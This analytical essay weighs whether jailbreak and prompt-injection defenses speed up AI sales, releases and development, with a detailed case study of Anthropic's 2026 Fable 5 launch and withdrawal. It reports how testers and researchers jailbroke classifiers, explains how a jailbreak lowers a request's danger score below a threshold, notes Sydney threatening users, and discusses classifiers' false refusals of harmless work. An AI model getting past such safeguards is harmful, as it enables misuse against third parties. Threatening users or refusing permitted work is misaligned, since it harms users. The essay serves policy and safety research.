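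Market shares alone can't show why customers chose a supplier, and Menlo had invested in Anthropic. The same estimates also suggest that capability attracted customers. In coding, Anthropic's share was 42% and OpenAI's 21%, a much larger lead than in business use as a whole, and programmers can quickly see which model writes better code. If guardrails were the main attraction, one might expect the lead to be largest in work such as customer service, where strangers might attack the model. Coding agents also face prompt injection, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

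Buyers may also respond to a reputation for robustness without being able to check it. 凤凰网 reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's security assurances. Good salespeople could therefore persuade some firms to deploy AI without any robustness research behind it, and buyers might not notice a real improvement. Nolan quotes experts who worried that OpenAI's free classifiers would give companies a false sense of security, since attackers can study them too.

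Security companies have bet on growing demand for protection of AI systems by buying companies that sell it. During 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. A business can add such a product to whichever model it prefers, so it doesn't have to wait for the model itself to become robust. The security company gets the money for that protection, though the protection may also persuade the business to buy more from the AI developer.

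Insurers could make robustness matter more by charging more to cover systems that lack it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) instead combines insurance for agents with a certificate based on tests that include jailbreaks and prompt injection. If large buyers began to require such certificates, a developer with weak defenses could lose sales even among customers who had never thought about attacks. RegAlert reports that the Bank of England's summary recommended minimum standards for AI suppliers, which could have the same effect.

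### Businesses that accept weak defenses

In September 2025 the US testing center CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents running the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to their task. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A US agency has some interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the tests by Struppek and colleagues also found that jailbreaks worked on newer Chinese models.

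Downloads are a poor measure of business use because they include those by hobbyists and researchers. Airbnb is a better example. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. CAISI had not tested Qwen in that evaluation, and Airbnb may well have added its own safeguards, but Chesky said the company used Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

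Even businesses that buy from the most careful developers get models that are far from immune to attack. Robert Trager, who codirects an AI governance center at Oxford, told Nolan that his group had accidentally found a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Adoption grew quickly while such weaknesses were publicly known.

Businesses can manage the risk of attacks partly by having people check the AI's work. In the DSIT survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, and another 17% reported some. An employee who reads a draft before sending it will catch many injected instructions and ordinary errors. But checking takes time, and it will not catch an attack that sends data out before the employee sees anything, as EchoLeak could have done. As companies give AI longer tasks, they will have to either check less or give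 up some of the savings, so demand for robustness may grow.

The evidence so far suggests that weak defenses delay the deployment of some AI agents and limit their permissions, mostly because of prompt injection. But weak defenses do not seem to keep many businesses from buying AI, and there is hardly any evidence that businesses hold back because outsiders could use a jailbroken model to hurt somebody else.

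### A study that could isolate the effect

No published study appears to have measured how much robustness adds to AI sales. The effect is hard to isolate mainly because developers usually release better defenses together with better models, and either could cause a later rise in sales.

A developer could get around this by giving a new defense to a random half of its business customers three months early, with the same model and price for everyone. The effect on spending would be

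effect = (change among early customers) − (change among the others).

Suppose average monthly spending rises from $10,000 to $13,000 among the early customers and from $10,000 to $12,000 among the rest. The defense then accounts for $1,000 of the early customers' monthly increase, and the other $2,000 would have come anyway. The developer would have to tell the early customers about the defense, since they can't respond to a defense they don't know about. It would also leave the other half less protected for three months, which could be hard to justify if the defense works well.

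Outside researchers could run a choice experiment instead. They would show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary agents that differ in ability, price and attack success rate, and ask which they would buy. If managers are on average indifferent between an agent at $30 a month with a 10% attack success rate and an equally able one at $40 with a 2% rate, they value each percentage point of reduction at $1.25 a month. A later round of an existing British government survey could include a few such choices. Interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). People may choose more cautiously in an imaginary purchase than in a real one, so the experiment would probably overstate how much attack success rates affect purchases.

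Either study should record the permissions that businesses give their agents as well as the number of subscriptions, because an agent allowed to make payments can be used far more than one that only drafts emails. Researchers would also need to know what each business spends with rival developers, to tell new spending from spending moved from one developer to another.

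## Safeguards as a condition for releasing a model

Weak defenses stop few businesses from buying AI, but they can lead a developer or a government to keep a model off the market, which affects every customer. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when Anthropic put a powerful new model on sale and had to withdraw it three days later. Anthropic brought the model back after training a better classifier.

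### How safety frameworks tie release to safeguards

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for and the protections the company will put in place before releasing a model that has them.

In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company could not establish that the model had this ability, but could not rule it out either, so it released the model with stricter protections, including Constitutional Classifiers and tighter security against theft. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 came out the same day with ordinary protections.

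OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it could and turned on the safeguards its framework requires for such models. In both cases the safeguards were ready in time, so neither release shows what the company would have done without them.

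The frameworks also leave room for judgment. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic sorts hacking ability into two tiers, which inform the protections it develops before a broad release. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but needs people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released that June, places their shared underlying model in Tier 1. Anthropic writes that it chose to add further safeguards against hacking because the model did so well on its tests.

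In biology, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applied the protections for that threshold. It judged that the model did not meet the higher threshold of being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It still added broader biology classifiers. The company therefore did more than its formal thresholds required in both areas, and a less cautious company with the same framework might have released the model with fewer safeguards.

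### From a restricted preview to a public product

Anthropic had been more specific in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Only selected organizations could use the model, to find and fix flaws in important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

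Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the month before the public release, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Taking that many people off other work strongly suggests that safeguards affected the launch.

On June 9 Anthropic released the underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale at double the price of the company's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Without safeguards, the model wrote a working attack in 88.4% of trials in a test on known Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's strongest publicly available model.

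Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers would rarely encounter it, but biologists often would, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. For developers who connect their own software to Fable 5, flagged requests are blocked unless they have set up a fallback.

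Another classifier looks for work on building leading AI models, such as designing the chips or the systems that train them. Anthropic added it because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. The classifier is meant to slow AI development, whereas critics of robustness research worry that such research speeds it up. It also hinders Anthropic's competitors, though its effect is probably small because they can use their own models or Opus 4.8.

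Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns of conversation for each task and could rewind or start over when blocked. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. A public contest on a similar system drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task and no universal jailbreak. But contestants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, while real attackers might do both.

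The UK AI Security Institute made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic released Fable 5 before this work was finished.

### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

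A simplified version shows how the margin works. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score s between 0 and 1 and blocks the request if s is above a threshold t. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by d. The disguised request gets through if

s − d ≤ t.

If a request for help with a serious attack scores 0.9 and the threshold for blocking is 0.5, a jailbreak has to lower the score by at least 0.4. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the jailbreak has to lower the score by at least 0.7, which should be harder. But the lower threshold can also block legitimate questions. For example, if a programmer at an online retailer asks why the shop's login page accepts expired passwords, and the question scores 0.3, it would be blocked at 0.2 but not at 0.5.

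The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less dangerous. With the threshold at 0.2, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 lets through requests that originally scored between 0.2 and 0.4. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed those requests even without the jailbreak. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. It takes narrow harmful jailbreaks more seriously, because they get the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and it is most concerned about universal jailbreaks.

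Anthropic says it accepted more false refusals so that it could release Fable sooner. In the system card, it writes that it "prioritized robustness and coverage of our classifiers in order to launch Fable more quickly". It planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. A developer with an imprecise classifier can either wait for a better one or release the model now and block more harmless requests. Research that makes classifiers more precise may then do more to improve the product than to speed up its release.

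### Withdrawn after three days

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular leading AI model.

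The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

The government gave few reasons in public, and Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the White House worried about China's access to the model, and the jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. If so, the jailbreak was much more serious than the one Anthropic describes.

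There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Only its safeguards kept Fable 5 from being one of the strongest hacking tools ever built, and somebody had found a weakness in them within days. Officials could not know how far others might extend it. The British testers had taken about two days to extend a different jailbreak from single questions to parts of an attack. A foreign intelligence service that found a similar weakness would not report it to Anthropic.

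Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

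Later tests supported Anthropic's claim about the flaws. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The tests show that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't rule out that a more skilled attacker would have gone further.

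Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they considered the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Veracode cofounder Chris Wysopal, argued that withdrawing the models hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use them to find flaws in their own code. He thought the usual remedy was to tell the developer and let it fix the weakness.

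Wysopal's argument also applies, to a lesser degree, to the classifiers. They block requests to find vulnerabilities because attackers and defenders start by asking for the same thing. Anthropic directed defenders to Opus 4.8 or to the restricted Mythos program, so a small security firm outside the program could not use the best tool.

Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been feuding for months over limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If hostility was behind the order, a stronger classifier might not have prevented it. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to start with a preview for government-approved partners. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

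On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity classifiers that Fable 5 has, so the department accepted limits on who could use the model instead. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Testers from CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

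If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new classifier prevented very little misuse. It blocked requests that many other models would answer, and made Fable 5 slightly worse for programmers. In that case, its benefit was almost entirely in getting the product back on the market. If the government's fears were justified, the classifier also closed a route to much more dangerous abilities. Either way, it is hard to say how much the classifier contributed to the government's decision, because Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for their tests. Before Fable 5 returned, Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

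### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a four-criterion scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
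| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would score low on capability gain and breadth. Its ease of use would hardly matter, since there would be little to gain from using it. The UK AI Security Institute's early jailbreak might score higher on breadth, because it worked on questions about both finding and exploiting flaws.

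Capability gain is close to uplift, so a jailbreak's score depends partly on what other developers' models can do. A jailbreak of Fable 5 scores low if a rival's model gives the same help without one, and its score falls as open-weight models improve. The least protected models on the market therefore affect how seriously everyone treats a weakness in a well-protected model.

Anthropic planned to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond, and to begin temporary repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. The June proposal did not specify what score would justify withdrawing a model, or who would decide when the developer and the government disagreed. A scale that settled those questions could help companies release models sooner, because a minor jailbreak would be less likely to lead to an unexpected ban.

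### What the suspension cost

No published figure shows how much revenue or how many customers Anthropic lost. In its stock market prospectus, the company listed the June order as an example of government action that could hurt its business and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warned there of possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase refers to the government's February measures, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

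The direct loss was probably modest. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. That is about $129 million a day, or about $2.4 billion over the 19 days before Fable 5 returned. But most of this money would have kept coming in, since customers could still use the other models. If Fable 5 would have raised revenue by 5% in those days, the suspension cost about $120 million; at 20%, it cost about $490 million. Either percentage could be too high for the first weeks, because many subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22.

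Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a rounded $17 billion and an operating loss. The suspension is a poor explanation for the slowdown because almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter. If anything, it should have made third-quarter growth look better by lowering second-quarter revenue. It could still have hurt later sales if customers no longer trusted that the product would stay available.

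During the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its IPO by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to about 78%. It attributed the change to the extra disclosures that regulators would have to review, not to weaker demand. Anthropic's prospectus was out by October, so the suspension did not stop it from preparing to list.

### Safeguards that put customers off

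The safeguards that let Anthropic release Fable 5 also made it harder to sell. The company decided to keep all requests and answers for 30 days so that its staff could investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Consumer accounts already worked this way, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change affected organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data.

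Those tend to be organizations with secrets to protect. On June 10 Reuters reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Reuters was relaying a report in The Verge, so the two reports are not independent. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI.

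Anthropic's data retention rule shows how commercial pressure can change a safeguard. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that in November 2026, around the time of Fable 5.2, the company began letting business customers keep their requests and answers on their own servers. This may bring back some cautious buyers, but it could also slow investigations if Anthropic's staff have to ask a customer for the data.

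False refusals can put buyers off while they are still evaluating a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues could not properly evaluate Fable 5 on harmless agent tasks because it refused more than half of them. In one set of hacking tests, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic did not publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because, with the fallback, it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A security company that ran such a test before buying would be evaluating the older model at twice its price.

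Enforcing its rules can also cost a company revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers Anthropic had flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that the company warned stricter enforcement could slow growth. The figure does not measure misuse, because some of those customers may have broken commercial terms without doing anything dangerous.

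These losses reduce the deployment effect but are unlikely to cancel it. A customer who dislikes the retention rule can go back to Opus 4.8, which still earns Anthropic something, whereas an unreleased model earns nothing from the public. Research could also remove some of the losses. For example, a classifier that recognized new attacks without stored conversations would make the retention rule less necessary and the product easier to sell.

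### What would have happened without good classifiers

Anthropic might have kept the model restricted indefinitely. In April it had tied a public release to better safeguards, and breaking that promise a few months before a planned stock market listing would have been embarrassing. But the reason for holding the model back would have weakened with time. By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Once anyone could download a similar model, keeping Fable 5 from paying customers would have protected few people from hacking, though the concern about biology might have lasted longer.

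A delay of some months is therefore more plausible than no release at all. But weak safeguards did not cause the whole delay between April and June. Fable 5 is built on a newer model than Mythos Preview and costs less than half as much to use, and Anthropic was still short of computing capacity when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic might not have been able to serve the public in April even with perfect classifiers.

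Anthropic could also have released the model on time with cruder filters. It did much the same in biology, sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. A similar filter for anything that looked like security work would have annoyed many programmers, but people who use the model to write reports or analyze contracts would hardly have noticed. If Anthropic would otherwise have used such a filter, research on precise classifiers increased sales to programmers but did not bring the release forward.

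A release with no special safeguards against hacking is the least likely outcome for Anthropic, although its framework may have permitted one. Other developers seem less strict. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both on sale, although FAR.AI's testers found them cheap to jailbreak.

The average effect on timing depends on how likely each outcome was:

months brought forward = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …,

where each p is the probability of an outcome without the classifiers and each m is how much later the model would then have come out. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Anthropic would have released Fable 5 on June 9 anyway, with cruder filters or none, and a 40% chance that it would have waited four months. The classifiers then brought the release forward by 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 months. Someone who thinks Anthropic would certainly have waited should use the full four months. These are guesses, and even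 Anthropic's managers may not know what they would have done.

The company could also have sold the model more widely through restricted access, as it already did with Mythos Preview. That would have brought in some money, though less than a public release. Anthropic's staff used the new model extensively before it went on sale, and would presumably have kept using it even if the company had not released it publicly.

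The June order made it harder for US developers to release their most capable models with weak safeguards. Before then, Anthropic could decide for itself whether its classifiers were good enough. Afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to expect that officials might delay or withdraw a model they considered too easy to jailbreak. This strengthens the premise that weak robustness holds back releases, at least for models with unusual hacking ability. How much robustness a developer needs remains unclear, because the government had withdrawn a model whose safeguards its own testers considered extraordinarily strong.

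## From earlier sales to faster scaling

A classifier that lets a developer release a model six weeks early speeds up AI development only if nobody else would have built a similar classifier in time and the extra sales lead developers to train larger models sooner. A critic would also have to show that this acceleration does more harm than the misuse the classifier prevents.

### Who would build the defenses anyway

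*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 10 (13%) were about robustness, 31 about improving human feedback, and 19 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The robustness category includes unfamiliar inputs as well as attacks, so probably fewer than 10 papers were about jailbreaks.

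Such a count is a poor measure of how hard companies work on defenses. It leaves out unpublished research, and Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, since the details of a defense can help people attack it. The count also ends before Anthropic published its work on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's decision to double its safeguards staff before releasing Fable 5 is better evidence of recent effort, though it covers only one developer.

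Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what companies gain from each kind of research. Robustness protects a company's reputation, as Microsoft found when its chatbot Sydney threatened users and damaged its own. It can help a company meet regulations for products such as surgical robots and driverless cars. Customers can also use a robust model where mistakes have serious consequences, so Delaney and colleagues call robustness work "key to further commercializing AI systems", even though it sometimes lowers peak performance. They expected companies to have much weaker motives to study some other topics, such as the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, on which they found no papers.

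If companies have strong reasons to build a defense, an outside researcher who builds it first saves only a little time. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal to study such questions, describes a common argument that if one researcher avoids a project that would advance capabilities, someone else will probably do it within six months. Its writer mostly agreed, after dropping some ambitious projects and seeing other people do them soon afterwards. But the writer also worried that researchers might believe the argument because it lets them carry on with their work, and knew of nobody who had evaluated the question thoroughly.

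The time saved limits the benefits of the research as well as its harms:

net benefit = d × (m − a × X)

Here d is the number of days by which the research brings a defense forward, and m is the harm from misuse that the defense prevents per day. For each of those d days, a is the number of days by which AI development moves forward, and X is the harm of one day's acceleration. Because d multiplies everything else, a smaller d makes the research matter less but can't turn a net harm into a net benefit. An outsider who develops a defense two months before a well-funded company would have adds little acceleration and little protection.

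The outsider's work may still differ from what the company would have done. Research on fraud against strangers, which companies have less reason to prevent, might produce a defense years earlier while adding few sales. Outsiders are also more likely to publish. A published defense could reach developers whose models attackers can jailbreak for less than $300. That would leave attackers with fewer vulnerable models to switch to, but it could also help those developers sell more.

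### Where the money for compute comes from

OpenAI relies heavily on investors. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But it spent $34 billion that year (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026), so revenue covered about 38% of its costs. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

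The gap has since grown. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that the company also raised its planned long-term spending on compute from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Over the same months it lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion, so it seems to expect customers to pay for the increase.

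Anthropic earns enough to pay for its current compute. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic (2026) then announced in November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

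With roughly $249 billion in cash, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue next month without canceling a training run. But it has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its cash would cover a little over half of what is due by then, and customers or new investors will have to supply the rest.

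More sales can slow training at first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips. When a developer is short of chips, as Anthropic was at the launch of Fable 5, serving a new customer may take computing power away from research. The revenue speeds up research only after it has paid for more data centers.

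### How many days a defense might add

A rough formula for the acceleration is

days gained = r × t × e × d,

where r is the share of a developer's revenue that depends on the defense, t is the share of its training compute that revenue pays for, e is the response of progress to compute, and d is the number of days the research saves. A response of 0.4 means that 10% less compute makes progress 4% slower.

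| Input (all assumed) | Moderate case | Extreme case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue that depends on the defense | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Training compute paid from revenue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response of progress to compute | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Days the research saves | 61 | 365 |
| Days gained | 3.7 | 58 |

In the moderate case, without the defense, the developer would lose 30% of its revenue for two months. Since revenue pays for half of its training compute, it would have 15% less compute, and its research would go 6% slower. Over 61 days, it would lose 3.7 days of research progress.

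Even the moderate case's estimate of 3.7 days is probably too high. Businesses mostly respond to weak defenses by limiting what an agent may do, so a single defense is unlikely to account for 30% of a large developer's sales. If it accounts for 10%, the gain is 1.2 days. The formula also covers only one developer. If the customers would otherwise have bought a rival's model, the rival has less money for its own research, and the industry as a whole gains less than 3.7 days.

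Gan's paper provides a check on the assumed response to compute of 0.4. It models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if developers put half of their compute into capability research and 22.1 months if they put in a quarter. Halving the research compute therefore lowers the average speed by about 19%, a response of 0.37. For small changes, the model implies a response of about 0.3. So 0.4 looks reasonable or slightly high, but Gan assumed the relationship between compute and progress rather than measuring it.

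Investors could make the effect larger, because they pay for the revenue they expect in later years. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualized October revenue. A defense that opened a new market might therefore attract much more investment than the first few months of sales would suggest.

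The formula leaves this out because it treats outside funding as fixed. If a developer that loses 30% of its revenue also loses 30% of its outside funding, it has 30% less training compute instead of 15%, and the gain doubles to 7.3 days in the moderate case and 117 days in the extreme case. If investors overreacted and withdrew 60% of the funding, the developer would lose 45% of its training compute, and the moderate gain would be 11 days. But investors might also ignore a two-month dip they expect to be temporary, which would leave the moderate gain at 3.7 days.

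In the 2023 thread, Christiano estimated that safety researchers who ignored externalities would speed up progress by less than 1%, assuming they made up a tenth of the field. He thought that adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because each added researcher contributes less and progress depends heavily on compute.

One percent of a year is 3.7 days, so a single defense in the moderate case would account for all the speedup Christiano allowed for safety research that year. The extreme case would add about five times as much speed as a 10% increase in capabilities researchers. This comparison is a good reason to doubt the extreme inputs, since few defenses can be worth 80% of a company's revenue and also be a full year ahead of everyone else. It is a weaker reason to doubt the moderate inputs, because Christiano was writing when AI companies earned far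 less than they do now. He was also mainly estimating the effect of researchers' work, which is easier to bound than the effect of a product's success.

One commenter objected that safety-minded people had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, such as RLHF. Christiano replied that AI researchers consistently overrate clever ideas compared with spending money on bigger models. He thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and that they had done so deliberately. If he is right, technical spillover from safety research is small, but revenue matters more because it pays for bigger models.

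### What a few days could cost

The harm from a gain of 3.7 days depends on how dangerous faster AI development is. Gan's paper uses a scenario in which three developers race and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything they have at stake. Safety knowledge grows with time, so slower development is safer. At racing speed, each additional month lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by about 0.083.

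A gain of 3.7 days is 0.12 months, which adds about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. This is multiplied by the 25% chance that the catastrophe would not otherwise have happened. The chance of catastrophe therefore rises by about 0.25 percentage points, assuming that all the leading developers speed up by the same amount.

To make up for that, a defense would have to prevent an equally bad disaster that otherwise had a 1 in 400 chance of happening during the 61 days. Hardly any jailbreak defense could do this. But the 75% is the upper end of the range Gan considers, which starts at 25%, and it comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a day of delay were worth only a hundredth of what this scenario implies, the disaster would need only a 1 in 40,000 chance of happening without the defense, which is much more plausible for a defense against biological weapons.

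Reasonable people disagree about the value of a day's delay by much more than a factor of a hundred, and some, like Altman, think reaching human-level AI soon would be safer. The inputs to the days-gained formula are also uncertain, but less so, so better sales data would do little to settle the dispute between critics and supporters of robustness research.

### When safer technology leads people to take more risks

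Critics also have an argument that does not depend on revenue. People often use a technology more dangerously when it becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence seems especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race.

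The post applies the idea to a single AI lab that chooses how capable a system to release. The lab wants to maximize

P × (C + k),

where P is the probability that the system causes no catastrophe, C is its capability, and k is how much better the lab considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. Suppose P = e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that other people have done. Raising C a little increases the value of success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when these are equal, so it chooses C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

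With k = 1, the results are as follows. The last column assumes that the lab gains nothing from a capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability the lab would choose | Chance of no catastrophe | Chance if capability stops at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

In the third column, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because the lab responds by releasing increasingly capable systems. Airplanes went through a similar stage. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. But once planes were safe enough for general use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from reckless flying. In the last column, safety likewise falls at first and then rises.

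These figures depend on the formula for P, and the post leaves open whether the effect is large for AI. The single lab in the model would also suffer from the catastrophe, whereas the victims of a jailbreak are mostly strangers to the developer. A developer that cares little about strangers already has less reason to hold back a dangerous model, so a better defense would reduce its restraint by less.

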